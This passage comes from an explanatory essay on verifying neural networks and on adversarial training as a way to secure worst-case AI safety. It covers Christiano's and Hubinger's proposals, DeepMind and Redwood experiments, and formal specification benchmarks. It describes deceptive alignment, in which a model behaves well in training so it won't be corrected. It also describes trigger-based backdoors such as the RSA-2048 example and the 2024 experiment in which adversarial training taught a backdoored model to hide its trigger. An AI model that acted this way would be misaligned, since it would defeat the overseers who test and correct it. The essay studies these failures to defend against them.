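Christiano replied that his broader plan could tolerate an overseer that is right only on average. If the overseer repeatedly searches for an input that makes the model misbehave, and one search in ten goes wrong, a tenth of the tests are wasted, but the model doesn't necessarily fail on a tenth of its inputs. He hoped these repeated searches would turn an average-case guarantee about the overseer into a worst-case guarantee about the model. But he accepted that the objection might apply to defining specifications in stages, and did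 not know how serious it was.

### An adversary with more attacks

Christiano's third suggestion was to verify systems without a written specification. It rests on duality, an idea from optimisation theory that pairs a search problem (the primal) with a proof problem (the dual). Here the adversary's primal problem is to find an input on which the system fails. A solution to the dual problem is a certificate that no such input exists. The most obvious certificate is a list of every input, each marked as checked, but it is exponentially long.

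A puzzle with five switches shows how to shorten a proof that checks every case. The switches form a ring, and no two neighbours may be on together. The system fails if three switches are on. An adversary can turn on two switches but never three, and one way to prove this is to check all 32 on-off settings. With 101 switches and failure at 51, there would be 2^101 settings to check, a 31-digit number.

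A switch counts as 1 if it is on and 0 if it is off. The rule then becomes an inequality for each pair of neighbours, whose two numbers add up to at most 1. Each switch appears in two of the five inequalities, so adding them together shows that twice the total is at most 5. The total is therefore at most 2.5, so three switches cannot be on. For 101 switches, adding the 101 inequalities gives a limit of 50.5, which rules out 51.

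This argument doesn't require a switch to be fully on or fully off, so the proof also holds against an adversary who may set every switch to one half, which reaches exactly 2.5. This is a relaxation, seen from the adversary's side. Allowing impossible attacks makes the adversary's search easy, because a linear program can find the best attack, and makes the certificate short. As with the earlier relaxations, some true claims become unprovable. If the system failed at 2.4, no real setting would violate the limit, but setting every switch to one half would.

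Christiano noted that each proof method gives the adversary a different set of extra attacks. For sum-of-squares proofs, the adversary looks for a "pseudodistribution", which resembles a probability distribution over attacks but need not be one. The ring is a rough illustration. Suppose someone reports that exactly one switch in every neighbouring pair is on, and that it is equally likely to be either. Each pair is possible by itself, but no setting of all five switches fits the report, because a ring with an odd number of switches can't alternate. Stronger proof methods reject more of these impossible attacks. The simplest sum-of-squares proof for the ring lowers the limit from 2.5 to about 2.24.

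In the puzzle, an impossible attack is easy to judge because half-on switches can be added up like any others. Christiano proposed starting with an overseer that recognises real catastrophes, extending it to judge impossible attacks too, and then training an adversary against it. Developers would never write down a specification. The result would have "a subtle statistical interpretation" and would not be a certificate in the traditional sense. ARC, a research organisation Christiano later founded, plans to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably small.

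He did not explain how to extend the overseer, which seems to be the hardest part. A person can judge whether a described action is catastrophic, but a half-on switch doesn't correspond to anything real that they could judge. To keep the guarantee, the extended overseer would have to flag at least one permitted attack whenever a real catastrophe is possible. If it flagged attacks too readily, no useful model would pass.

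### The cost of consulting the overseer

When a forum for alignment researchers republished the post, a commenter doubted that any of these techniques could scale and still give guarantees. The commenter accepted that verification could in theory pass guarantees from one model to another, but expected this to take a lot of resources. Most verification methods assume fast, unlimited access to the specification, but each judgement by an overseer takes a lot of resources. Developers could consult the overseer only a limited number of times, and would have to extend those judgements to every possible input.

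Reluplex shows why this is a concern. Its proofs of property 1 took about 1.5 million case splits. If each split had required an hour of a human overseer's time, the proofs would have taken about 170 years.

Christiano replied that the specification should be compared with the model being verified. In his proposal, the specification is itself a model that takes somewhat more compute than the one under test, so verification should take only somewhat more compute. Making the specification much faster than the model under test would hardly help. This reply answers the worry about human time once a model of the overseer exists, but it doesn't show that developers can get an accurate one.

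The commenter called the reply fair, then raised a concern about the number of queries. A worst-case guarantee might take orders of magnitude more queries to the model and the specification than training does, and the ratio might get worse in more complex environments. Christiano doubted that this holds in general. He considered a property that is easy to satisfy, meaning that a network with random weights already has it and any given network is similar to one that has it. If the task is also hard enough to use nearly all of the model's capacity, training would take a lot of computation anyway, and verification might not add much. The commenter agreed that the growth in queries was not inevitable and so was not a clear obstruction.

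That was a limited concession, and the commenter had still seen no reason to expect a strong argument for good worst-case performance. Christiano's examples of easy properties are also about how many networks have them, and a property that almost every network has can still take a lot of computation to prove for a particular one.

### DeepMind's programme

A group at DeepMind was meanwhile building verifiers. Its leader, Pushmeet Kohli, described its aims in *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind's plan to make AI systems robust & reliable* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019). The group wanted to test whether systems meet their specifications, train them to do so, and then prove that they do with a formal mathematical argument instead of a statistical one. Kohli and colleagues presented the same three lines of work in March 2019. They defined a bug as any behaviour that violates a system's specification, which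 might be a safety constraint, a law of physics, or robustness to small changes in the input.

To test agents that learn by trial and error, researchers built two kinds of adversary. One searches for situations in which the agent earns the least reward. The other learns from experience which situations are most likely to make the agent fail, and concentrates the tests there. Within minutes, the adversaries found failures that random testing would have taken days to uncover or would have missed completely.

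The group's work on training is relevant to Christiano's hope about complexity. Dvijotham and colleagues trained two networks together, a predictor that labels images and a verifier that helps to bound how badly the predictor can err. The verifier supplies the weights for a dual proof, like the weights on the five inequalities in the switch puzzle. Multiplying each inequality by 0.5 gives the limit of 2.5. Multiplying by 0.4 instead shows that 0.8 times the total is at most 2. The remaining 0.2 times the total is at most 1, since there are only five switches, so the total is at most 3. This bound is true but too weak to rule out three switches. Similarly, a poor guess by the verifier network loosens the bound but never makes it false, so the proof is sound even though the network is fallible.

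| Images | Largest change per pixel (brightness from 0 to 1) | Error without attack, ordinary training | Error without attack, trained to be verifiable | Error under attack, trained to be verifiable | Proved limit on error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.1 | 0.77% | 1.20% | 2.87% | 4.44% |
| House numbers | 0.01 | 6.57% | 16.59% | 33.14% | 37.56% |
| Small colour photographs | 0.03 | 26.27% | 51.36% | 67.28% | 73.33% |

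For networks with ordinary training, the proved limit on the error rate was 100% on all three datasets, which is no guarantee. The limit was also 100% for adversarially trained networks, although one with a design similar to the verifiable network's had almost the same error rate on photographs under attack, 68.08%. Training for verifiability therefore made proof much easier, as Christiano had hoped. It was also fast, with the digit classifier matching Wong and Kolter's guarantee after six minutes of training, compared with their five hours.

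Training for the guarantees made the network much less accurate. On the photographs, the verifiable network made nearly twice as many mistakes as the ordinary one, even without any attack. When Dvijotham and colleagues gave the guarantee less weight in training, accuracy improved and the proved limit got worse. This is at best partial evidence about Christiano's proposal, because he had in mind a property that a capable model could easily satisfy, whereas resisting every small change to a picture competes with labelling pictures well.

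Training turned out to matter more than a sophisticated verifier. For comparison, Dvijotham and colleagues fixed all the dual weights at zero, which reduces the method to interval arithmetic. On digits, this raised the limit only from 4.44% to 5.00%. Kohli and colleagues reported that later work with interval arithmetic achieved lower provable error rates than earlier methods on both digits and photographs, though researchers had expected such a simple technique to do worse.

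*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* noted that verified models had grown to more than a million parameters and suggested that verifying agents of practical size might soon be possible. Specifications had not advanced as far. Kohli and colleagues acknowledged that most research on adversarial examples still concerned small changes to images. They named "learning specifications" as a direction for future work, because correct behaviour is often hard to state precisely. They proposed starting with the partial specifications that people can write and learning the rest from people's evaluations of the system's behaviour. Researchers attempted this in later years.

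In the interview that Bensinger reproduced, Christiano was enthusiastic about the group's work on testing and verification and wanted researchers to extend the techniques to richer specifications. But he thought the most concerning long-run cases involve systems that understand perfectly well what people want and aren't trying to help them get it. Better communication of human wishes would not prevent those cases. Kohli placed more weight on communication. In Wiblin and Harris's interview, he described training examples as only a partial specification of the behaviour people expect, and he agreed that working out what to verify would be harder than verifying it.

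## Why the amplification agenda turned to relaxed adversarial training, 2019–2022

In January 2019 Christiano published an updated version of his 2018 post. The update, which appeared under the titles "Worst-case guarantees" and "Training robust corrigibility", kept adversarial training and transparency and added "relaxations", but no longer gave verification its own heading.

Relaxed adversarial training kept part of verification. It still gave the adversary extra attacks, including impossible ones, but dropped the certificate that rules them all out.

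### Acceptable behaviour

A worst-case guarantee has to say what must never happen. Christiano called the minimum standard acceptability. He didn't list forbidden acts, but asked for a standard that meets two conditions:

1. If a model always behaves acceptably and also earns a high reward on average, people can be happy with it.
2. Requiring a model always to behave acceptably doesn't make a hard task much harder.

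The first condition keeps the standard from being too lax, and the second keeps it from being too strict. Under this standard, a self-driving car crashing is tragic but acceptable, while the car deliberately covering up the crash is unacceptable. A car that crashed constantly would be useless, but ordinary training can deal with that because the car's average reward would be low. Christiano also gave the example of a chess program that murders its opponent. This is clearly unacceptable, and it gets no harder to recognise as the program gets better at chess.

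These conditions describe what a good specification would achieve but do not provide one. Someone still has to judge which behaviour is acceptable, and Christiano's plan assigned that role to the amplified overseer.

Evan Hubinger worked through the approach at OpenAI, with Christiano as his mentor. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) begins with the obvious method of penalising unacceptable behaviour during training along with poor performance. Hubinger expected any safe system to include something like this, but he didn't think it was enough, because the resulting guarantee covers only average behaviour, and only if deployment resembles training. A model that does its own planning may also come to pursue a different objective from the one its developers trained it on. Inner alignment is the problem of preventing this. In the worst version of this failure,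 called deceptive alignment, the model works out what its developers want and behaves well during training so that they won't change it.

Statistics can help with some unacceptable behaviour. Suppose a model fails at random, equally often in training and deployment, and the absence of failures in training implies a 1% chance of at least one failure in a deployment of a million steps. If irreparable harm takes two failures, Hubinger roughly approximates the risk as 1% squared, or one in 10,000. If the two failures must be consecutive, the risk is about one in ten billion.

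Even a deceptive model would risk being corrected whenever it misbehaved if it couldn't tell training from deployment. If developers correct any misbehavior in training and the two periods are equally long, a model that wants to misbehave at least once in deployment does best by misbehaving at random, at a low rate that gives it an even chance of getting through training without misbehaving. If it gets through, it has an even chance of misbehaving at least once in deployment. But a deceptive model would look for differences between training and deployment, so developers would have to remove every difference it could detect.

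### An input that no adversary can construct

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number published as a challenge to codebreakers. It is the product of two primes, which nobody knew when Christiano wrote. A computer can check two candidate factors almost instantly by multiplying them, but finding the factors was far beyond any known method.

Christiano imagined a model that scans each input for the factors of RSA-2048, behaving badly if it finds them and well otherwise. Even an adversary who understood exactly how the model works would have to factor the number to construct an input on which it fails. But someone may eventually publish the factors, and the model might then come across them in deployment.

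Christiano called the example silly, but it illustrates a common difficulty. Recognising an input with some property can be much easier than producing one. Hubinger's other examples included a model that misbehaves once the year is 2030, and one that waits for a proof of the then unproven Riemann hypothesis. In the last case the adversary couldn't even show that a triggering input existed, whereas with RSA-2048 it could, because mathematicians knew that the number wasn't prime.

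A proof over all inputs would not have this blind spot. An input containing the factors exists even if nobody can write it down, so the claim that the RSA model behaves acceptably on every input is false, and a sound verifier can't prove it. If the verifier computed a loose bound on the part of the network that checks the factors, the bound would allow for the check to succeed. The verifier would then return "unknown", and developers would know that they had no guarantee. The verifier would need the factors only to produce a counterexample.

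The same looseness would also keep some harmless models from being certified. Suppose a model misbehaves only when shown two whole numbers, both smaller than a certain large prime, whose product is that prime. No such numbers exist, so the model never misbehaves, but a verifier that can't establish that the large number is prime would not certify the model.

### Descriptions in place of inputs

Christiano proposed letting the adversary describe a situation instead of constructing it. For example, the adversary can submit "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" without knowing the factors. Such a description is called a pseudo-input. The overseer judges whether the model would behave unacceptably in the situation described, and training penalises the model if it would. Allowing pseudo-inputs relaxes the adversary's task, which would otherwise require a concrete input.

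The set of allowed descriptions must be broad enough for an adversary to find one on which a bad model fails, but narrow enough that a good model can pass on all of them. Christiano wanted to exclude descriptions such as "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", because any model fails on that one by definition. A subtler false alarm could arise if an adversary found a unit inside the network whose activation would produce unacceptable text, and described "an input that activates this unit" when no real input does.

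In an online discussion of the RSA example, one participant suggested letting the adversary alter the model's internals, reasoning that a small change would make a deceptive model openly hostile. Flipping the result of the factor check would be enough to expose the RSA model. Another participant replied that a model could implement the check in an obfuscated form, and that determining whether two circuits compute the same function is computationally hard in general. The adversary might then need to make very large changes, which could make a harmless model misbehave too.

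### Hubinger's formula

Hubinger preferred to weight descriptions by how likely they are in deployment, instead of dividing them into allowed and forbidden ones. Writing a for a description, his approximation is

P(unacceptable) ≈ the maximum over a of P(a) × P(unacceptable | a)

Here P(a) is the probability that an input in deployment fits the description, and P(unacceptable | a) is the probability that the model behaves unacceptably when the input fits.

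Suppose that one input in a million will contain the factors of RSA-2048, and that the model misbehaves on such inputs with probability 0.9. The chance of failure on a single input is then nine in ten million, but over a million independent inputs the chance of at least one failure is about 59%. A test set of a few thousand inputs would almost certainly reveal no failures. Weighting failures by the probability of the input also addresses "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone". The model fails on these by definition, but if it is a good model, they are so improbable that the weighted probability of failure stays close to zero.

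A training step uses the amplified model in several roles:

1. As the adversary, it proposes a description on which the model seems likely to behave unacceptably.
2. As the overseer, it estimates how likely an input fitting the description is to occur in deployment.
3. It then estimates how likely the model is to behave unacceptably on such an input.
4. The training procedure multiplies the two estimates and adjusts the model to make the product smaller.

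Hubinger noted that probabilities are hard to define for purely logical questions, and suggested asking the overseer to price a contract instead. The contract pays $1 if the factors appear and the model misbehaves, pays nothing if they appear and the model behaves well, and refunds the buyer if they never appear. If the overseer would pay up to 90 cents for it, the overseer's probability that the model misbehaves, given that the factors appear, is 0.9.

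The formula takes the maximum over descriptions rather than the sum, so it can underestimate the risk. A model with a thousand unrelated triggers, each as likely and as harmful as the RSA one, would misbehave on about nine inputs in 10,000. If the adversary describes only one trigger at a time, the formula gives nine in ten million. The approximation is exact if some description covers all the unacceptable inputs. That description can cover other inputs too, as a commenter pointed out after Hubinger had thought it couldn't. "Any input at all" would work, since it has probability 1 and its conditional failure rate is the overall failure rate.

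That makes the formula exact but doesn't make the problem any easier, because the original problem was to estimate the overall failure rate. Hubinger accepted that either the adversary must find an informative description or the overseer must work out for itself when the model would fail.

### What the overseer has to know

The overseer can't run the model on the factors of RSA-2048. It has to predict the model's behaviour from its internals, by finding the part that multiplies two numbers and compares the result with RSA-2048, and working out what that part controls. Hubinger therefore concluded that the scheme has little chance of working without a good enough method of transparency.

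He wanted tools that show what the model has learned about the world, which factors most affect its decisions, what it would do in situations that nobody can construct, and what objective any internal search optimizes for. Developers might achieve this transparency by inspecting a finished model, rewarding transparency during training, or designing the network with parts that are easier to tell apart. One of his sketches separates a model into a world model, a search procedure and an objective, so that the overseer only has to judge the objective and check that the other parts are neutral between values. One reader doubted that powerful models would separate so neatly.

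The overseer must also be calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often things actually happen. To estimate P(a), it needs some idea of what deployment will be like, and Hubinger worried that this knowledge might help a deceptive model decide when to misbehave. P(unacceptable | a) is even harder to estimate, because the overseer can't sample from situations it can't construct. Hubinger saw some hope here, because only conditions that the model can recognise should affect its behaviour, and an overseer built from copies of the model should know about all of them. Calibration would still be hard to check, because it would take millions of forecasts to find out whether events given a one-in-a-million chance happen that often.

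Building the overseer out of the model creates another problem, because a model that has become deceptive may corrupt its own overseer. Hubinger suggested building the overseer from an older version of the model that developers still trust. If developers save the model regularly and catch a problem, the trusted overseer can find where the unacceptable behaviour began by repeatedly halving the range of suspect versions, which takes about ten checks for a thousand saved versions. Developers can then retrain from just before that point. This works only if the overseer checks the model often enough during training to catch the problem before the model learns to deceive it.

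The overseer should be uncertain by default and approve a model only if the model is transparent enough that the overseer would have noticed any unacceptable behaviour. Like a sound but incomplete verifier, it may therefore reject acceptable models. According to Hubinger, the hard part is finding a capable model that can pass, because the model has to be transparent enough for the overseer to be confident that it is acceptable, without becoming much less useful.

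But the overseer's confidence is a judgement that can be wrong, unlike a sound proof. A low penalty in Hubinger's scheme means only that the adversary found no description that worried the overseer. The model may still fail on a real input if the adversary missed the right description, or if the overseer misread the model or estimated the probabilities wrongly. Even when everything works as intended, the scheme gives a small estimated probability of failure rather than the zero that a proof would give.

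### A property that is easier to check

One commenter worried that training against the overseer's judgement would produce a model that only appears acceptable, making deception harder to detect. Hubinger agreed that this was one of the main concerns, but replied that the judgement needs to work only before the model becomes deceptive. At that stage, he argued, the model is not actively trying to trick anyone. The danger is that training exploits errors in the judgement, which he regarded as an ordinary and solvable problem.

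He hoped to use the overseer to enforce a simpler condition that rules out deception and is easy to check, such as myopia. A myopic model's objective covers only its current answer. A deceptive model gives up something now for an advantage after training, which a myopic model has no reason to do. The overseer would then have to establish one fact about the model's objective, instead of predicting what the model would do in every future situation.

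Myopia would have been the kind of "easy" property that Christiano had wanted for verification, but Hubinger was describing a hope, since nobody had a formula for myopia that a verifier could take as P. Even if a model is myopic now, it may not stay that way. Hubinger described models that behave well only because they haven't yet thought of a better strategy, and that would become deceptive with more time or information.

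In 2020 Hubinger compared eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI. He assessed whether each would give the model the right objective, whether the model would adopt it, and whether the training process and the finished system could compete with less safe alternatives. Five of the proposals had relaxed adversarial training in their names, usually combined with some form of amplification, three others had transparency tools, and none had verification.

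### Reasons given and reasons inferred

Neither Christiano nor Hubinger seems to have announced a decision to set verification aside. Christiano came closest to giving reasons in 2018, when he said he expected any solutions to the problems of specification and complexity to be partial and to need other methods as well. Hubinger explained that he wanted to relax the adversary's task because some inputs are too hard to construct, which is a reason to go beyond ordinary adversarial training but doesn't count against verification.

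Any further explanation is inference. The most likely one is that the overseer replaced the specification. The overseer judges by answering questions in ordinary language, and nobody can use inequalities to define the set of inputs that fit a description such as "a situation in which the operators are about to switch the model off". Size was probably another reason, since OpenAI's language model GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in 2019, while the largest verified networks had about a million.

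Hubinger did suggest a limited use for formal proof. The adversary could be a theorem prover, trained to prove that the model misbehaves whenever an input meets some description, and rewarded for choosing descriptions that inputs are likely to meet. This would be simpler than a general-purpose adversary, and so perhaps easier to trust. But it would look for proofs of misbehavior, so not finding one would not show that the model was safe.

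### Redwood's injury classifier

In 2022, the nonprofit Redwood Research ran the first serious test of adversarial training for this purpose. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) used a language model that reads three sentences of a fan-fiction story and writes the next one. They wanted it never to introduce a new injury. Ziegler explained in an AXRP interview, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), that injuries stood in for the catastrophic behaviour of a future system, and that the team hoped to prevent injuries whatever the input.

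The team left the story generator unchanged and trained a second network, a classifier, to reject sentences that describe injuries. The system kept generating sentences until the classifier accepted one. The team could make the classifier very strict without making the stories noticeably worse, which fits Christiano's second condition, that avoiding unacceptable behaviour shouldn't make the task much harder.

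Contractors then tried to write passages that clearly described an injury but that the classifier accepted. Some worked unaided, while others used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier's output and suggested replacements. The team also used a language model to paraphrase examples that had already fooled the classifier. The team added the successful attacks to the training data, retrained the classifier and repeated the process.

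The strict filter worked well on ordinary stories even before adversarial training. It reduced the share of sentences with new injuries from about 2.4% to 0.003%, close to the lowest rate the team could measure. But contractors using the tool took only 13 minutes on average, at a cost of about $8, to find a passage that the filter missed.

| Average time to find a failure | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
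|---|---|---|
| Contractors with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Contractors without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time needed to find a failure, so an attacker with twice as many hours could still find as many as before. The remaining failures tended to be milder, with injuries implied rather than stated, but the failure rate on ordinary stories did not improve. The tool that helped contractors find failures was also less powerful than the team had first thought. An early version of the paper informally described a tenfold advantage, but when timed, contractors were less than twice as fast with the tool as without it.

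The paper *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* presented these results as an increase in robustness to the attacks used in training. A few months after first announcing the project, Redwood Research said that its original tone had been too positive. The team had aimed for a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury. They believed this would have been the first demonstration of a deep learning system avoiding, with extremely high reliability, a catastrophe that is hard to define formally. The system fell well short of that aim, and some of its remaining failures were egregious. The team didn't claim this showed that the approach can't work, because better choices in training might have given a better result.

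The experiment tested only the unrelaxed part of the proposal, since the adversaries had to write real passages rather than use pseudo-inputs. Highlighting influential words is a very limited form of transparency. The overseers were people judging short texts, which is much easier than judging the plans of a system more capable than they are. The disappointing result is therefore weak evidence about relaxed adversarial training, but it is a bad sign for any plan that relies mainly on the unrelaxed search.

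### Later evidence

Later work weakened the case for relying on search. Like Redwood's classifier, the defences of the Go program KataGo helped against known attacks but let new ones through. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out that users may also search for failures with more resources than the developers had. Developers don't always fix even the failures they could know about. In May 2026 attackers with little skill got past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese language model, in 98% to 100% of attempts in every area tested, and a published attack on the previous model worked on it unchanged.

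*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that when one network supplies the training signal for another, training pushes the second network to find and exploit the first one's mistakes. The risk is lower if the first network is a transparency tool whose outputs aren't used in training. Hubinger's scheme is exposed to this problem because it trains the model directly on the overseer's estimates. Amplification might reduce the exposure, because developers have some control over how hard the training process searches and could steer it away from inputs that are likely to fool the overseer.

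The closest test of the RSA-2048 case came in 2024, when Hubinger, by then at Anthropic, and colleagues trained language models to misbehave when they saw a particular trigger. In one experiment, a model wrote a hostile sentence whenever its input contained a marker indicating that it was in deployment. The researchers searched for inputs without the marker that produced the same behaviour, and trained the model not to respond that way to them. The model stopped misbehaving on those inputs but still misbehaved when the marker appeared. Adversarial training had taught it to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it looked safer to anyone who didn't know the trigger.

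## Attempts to specify and verify meaningful properties, 2019–2026

Verification researchers tried to express more meaningful properties in a form that a verifier could check, while alignment researchers in the same years relied on an overseer to judge what is acceptable.

### What is missing from "acceptable"

An ACAS Xu rule defines the input set X by a few inequalities on five physical readings, and the output property P by a comparison among five scores. The requirement "the assistant always behaves acceptably" does not define X or P.

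For a chatbot, the obvious candidate for X is every string of text up to some length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10^94 strings of 20 pieces, nearly all of them gibberish. A single meaningless string that produces a bad reply would make the claim false, even if nobody would ever send it. The difficulty is the gibberish rather than the number of strings, since a box of pixel values also contains an astronomical number of pictures. Limiting X to plausible strings would exclude the gibberish, but no one has a formula for plausibility, and an attacker can send implausible strings.

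The condition on outputs is at least as hard to write. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, give the example of a user who asks whether it is safe to take some painkillers with a glass of wine. "Yes, that's fine" could be a dangerous reply to that question but a good one if the user had asked about water. P therefore has to relate the reply to the question instead of just listing forbidden replies. Often it also has to relate the reply to facts outside the conversation, such as which painkillers the user has. Specifications about effects in the world, which a later section covers, have the same difficulty on a larger scale.

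### Richer formulas

Before 2019, most specifications were linear in the network's outputs. Local robustness, for example, requires the score for "sloth" minus the score for "race car" to be positive. Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, extended verifiers to properties of the form

F(x, f(x)) ≤ 0 for every x in X

where F can be one of a broad class of non-linear functions.

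One of their examples is a network that simulates a pendulum with friction, taking its position and speed and predicting both a moment later. The pendulum can't gain energy, so the property to verify is E(f(x)) ≤ E(x) for every state x, where f is the network. The energy E is mgh + ½ml²ω², where m is the mass, g the strength of gravity, h the height, l the length and ω the angular speed. The squared speed makes the property non-linear. The property is as exact as an ACAS Xu rule and has a clear physical meaning, but only because physicists had already worked out the formula for energy.

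Another specification from Qin and colleagues weights mistakes by how serious they are. For a self-driving car, mistaking a dog for a cat is tolerable, but mistaking a tree for another car is not. They give each wrong label j a distance d_j from the true one and require the expected distance, the sum of d_j × P(j|x), to be at most ε. Suppose the picture shows a dog, "cat" is at distance 1, "tree" is at distance 10, and ε is 1. A classifier that gives 30% to "dog", 69% to "cat" and 1% to "tree" passes with an expected distance of 0.79, even though its top label is wrong. If it instead gave 85% to "dog" and 15% to "tree", its top label would be right, but it would fail because the expected distance would be 1.5.

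The probabilities come from the network's scores y_j through the softmax function, which divides e^(y_j) by the sum of all such terms. Multiplying both sides of the condition by that sum removes the fraction and leaves

the sum over j of e^(y_j) × (d_j − ε) ≤ 0

If a score y has known bounds l and u, the curve e^y between those bounds lies on or below the straight line joining its end points. The verifier allows e^y to take any value between the curve and the line, much as the triangle relaxation does for a ReLU. Standard software can solve the resulting problem, and the method is sound but incomplete.

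This made P more meaningful, but in the label example X was still a small box around one picture. People also had to supply the distances, for instance from an existing hierarchy that groups hamsters and mice under small mammals. That is feasible for a fixed list of labels, but there is no such list of a chatbot's possible replies.

Researchers have since written more demanding formulas. In the 2025 competition described by Kaulen and colleagues, one benchmark uses networks that predict how to run a power grid. The predictions must not violate the grid's physical constraints by more than a tolerance. For instance, the net power at each node has to match the flows in the lines connected to it. The equations for these constraints contain sines and cosines, which the competition's file format for specifications can't express, so the benchmark's designers built the equations into the network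 as extra layers. The verifier then only had to check a simple limit on the final output. The best tool proved 58 of the 69 properties, refuted 5 and left 6 undecided.

In principle this trick works for anything a network can compute, which makes it tempting to train a network to compute the parts of a specification that nobody can write down.

### Inputs from a generative model

A box of pixel values describes a situation on the road poorly. A generative model, here a network that draws realistic images from a few numbers, can describe it better. In another of the competition's benchmarks, the generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and draws what a car's camera would see with another vehicle that far ahead. A second network estimates the distance from the picture. Together they form one network with five inputs. The property to verify is that the estimated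 distance stays close to the requested one while all five inputs vary within small ranges.

This restores some of what made ACAS Xu manageable, because a small range for each of the five inputs now corresponds to a range of scenes that a person could describe. Having so few inputs probably also helped the verifiers. Some of these networks have tens of millions of parameters, but three tools settled all 21 problems, proving 9 and refuting 12.

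In a similar benchmark, a generator that has learned how handwritten digits look when slanted produces a range of versions of a given digit, and the classifier must label all of them correctly. The best tools proved this property in 65 cases and refuted it in the other 7.

These proofs cover only the pictures that the generator produces from the allowed numbers. If the generator never learned to produce a vehicle at night, the guarantee doesn't extend to night driving. A counterexample is also ambiguous, because the generator may have placed the vehicle at the wrong distance, and the estimate that violates the property could then be correct. The property can also hold when both networks are wrong, if their mistakes match.

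A three-dimensional scan of a scene can replace the learned generator. In a benchmark made from scans of rooms, the classifier must still recognise the object in front of the camera after the camera moves or turns slightly. The property is easy to understand, but the movements are tiny. Kaulen and colleagues give examples of 0.01 millimetres and 0.00025 degrees. The benchmark then converts each movement into lower and upper limits for every pixel, so the verifier's input is again a box.

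### Another network as the judge

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, put a learned network into the specification itself. Their motivating property is that a self-driving car must slow down whenever a stop sign is in view. Nobody can define "stop sign" in terms of pixels, so they propose training a second network g to recognise stop signs and then proving

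if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate"

The verifier treats f and g as two sets of equations with the same input, so Xie and colleagues could adapt Marabou, an existing tool that uses the Reluplex method, without substantially changing its core.

Xie and colleagues tested the idea on very small networks. In one experiment, a classifier of traffic signs had to agree with a detector trained to recognise one kind of sign. The pictures were 16 by 16 pixels, and the detector had three hidden layers of five units each. The tool proved agreement for every traffic-sign network. For handwritten digits, it found counterexamples to the same property in every case except one, where it ran out of time. Xie and colleagues suspected that the low resolution of the sign pictures explained the successes. Another possibility, worth checking in any result like this, is that the property held trivially. An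 "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" condition is never met, so every classifier would pass if the detector never answered "yes".

The tool also checked whether two networks trained for the same task always give nearly the same scores, and it found a counterexample every time. This check resembles Christiano's proposal to verify a fast model against a slow, trusted one. The counterexamples aren't strong evidence against that proposal, because nobody had trained these networks to satisfy the property. But being good at the same task was not enough to make them agree on every input.

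A learned network can also restrict the inputs that a property covers. An autoencoder is trained to compress its input and then reconstruct it, and it usually reconstructs inputs badly when they are unlike its training data. Xie and colleagues limited a property of digit classifiers to inputs that the autoencoder reconstructs with a small error. The counterexamples had often been random noise without this limit, but now they looked much more like digits, which makes them more useful to a developer. However, the guarantee excludes any genuine but unusual digit that the autoencoder reconstructs badly, and it has to cover any nonsense that the autoencoder reconstructs well.

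The same experiment shows how easily a formula can fail to capture the property described in words. The stated property was that the classifier labels familiar-looking inputs correctly and with high confidence. The formula requires that if the classifier chooses a label c, its confidence in c is high. It does not refer to the digit actually in the picture, so a classifier that is always confident and always wrong would satisfy it.

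### A proof that includes the judge's mistakes

The same approach could in principle handle acceptability. Suppose g(x, y) is a learned judge that gives a positive score if output y is acceptable on input x. This is the idea of using a model of the overseer as the specification, with the sign reversed. A verifier then proves that

g(x, f(x)) > 0 for every x in X

The proof establishes only that g approves of everything f does on X, so it inherits g's mistakes.

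Imagine a network that chooses a dose of medicine for patients who weigh between 40 and 100 kilograms. The true safe limit is 2 milligrams per kilogram up to a weight of 60 kilograms, and 120 milligrams for anyone heavier. The judge learned from records of patients who weighed less than 60 kilograms, and came out as

g(x, y) = 2x + 1 − y

where x is the weight and y the dose. For patients like those in the records, this is wrong by at most 1 milligram. The network under test computes f(x) = 2x, so g(x, f(x)) = 1 at every weight. The property holds across the whole range of weights, and a verifier would prove it at once. But a patient who weighs 100 kilograms gets 200 milligrams, which is 80 more than the safe limit.

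Proving that a judge g approves every output of a network f doesn't give a worst-case guarantee that those outputs are right if g has only been shown to be accurate on average. Suppose g is right about 99.9% of the input–output pairs in a test. Since f picks only one output for each input, all of its outputs could be among the 0.1% of pairs that g gets wrong.

Xie and colleagues recommend training the judge on different data from the network under test, and preferably giving it a different design. They also suggest that regulators could publish reference networks for others to verify against. Training the judge separately makes the two networks less likely to share a mistake by chance, but this protection weakens if developers keep training the network under test until the proof succeeds.

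A failed proof may be more informative than a successful one because the counterexample is a specific input on which f and g disagree. At least one of them is probably wrong there, and a person can inspect the input to decide which. The faulty specification for ACAS Xu was found this way.

### Verifying a sentence classifier

The safeNLP benchmark applies verification to language, using two small classifiers. One recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, and the other recognises medical queries. Both tasks matter because European law requires chatbots to disclose that they aren't human when asked, and a chatbot that gives medical advice can do harm.

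Casadio and colleagues intend such classifiers as filters in front of a larger system. If the filter detects the question, the system can give a fixed reply without running the chatbot. This avoids most of the difficulty with outputs, because P only has to require the label "positive".

It leaves the problem of describing all the ways to ask a question. The benchmark's designers build each input region in four steps:

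1. They take a sentence such as "Are you a robot?" and generate variants of it. Some have typing errors or altered words, and others are rephrasings by a chatbot called Vicuna.
2. A language model called Sentence-BERT helps turn each variant into a list of 30 numbers, called an embedding. Sentences with similar meanings should get similar numbers.
3. For each of the 30 numbers, they take the lowest and highest values among the variants. These limits define a box.
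4. A verifier tries to prove that the classifier labels every point in the box "positive".

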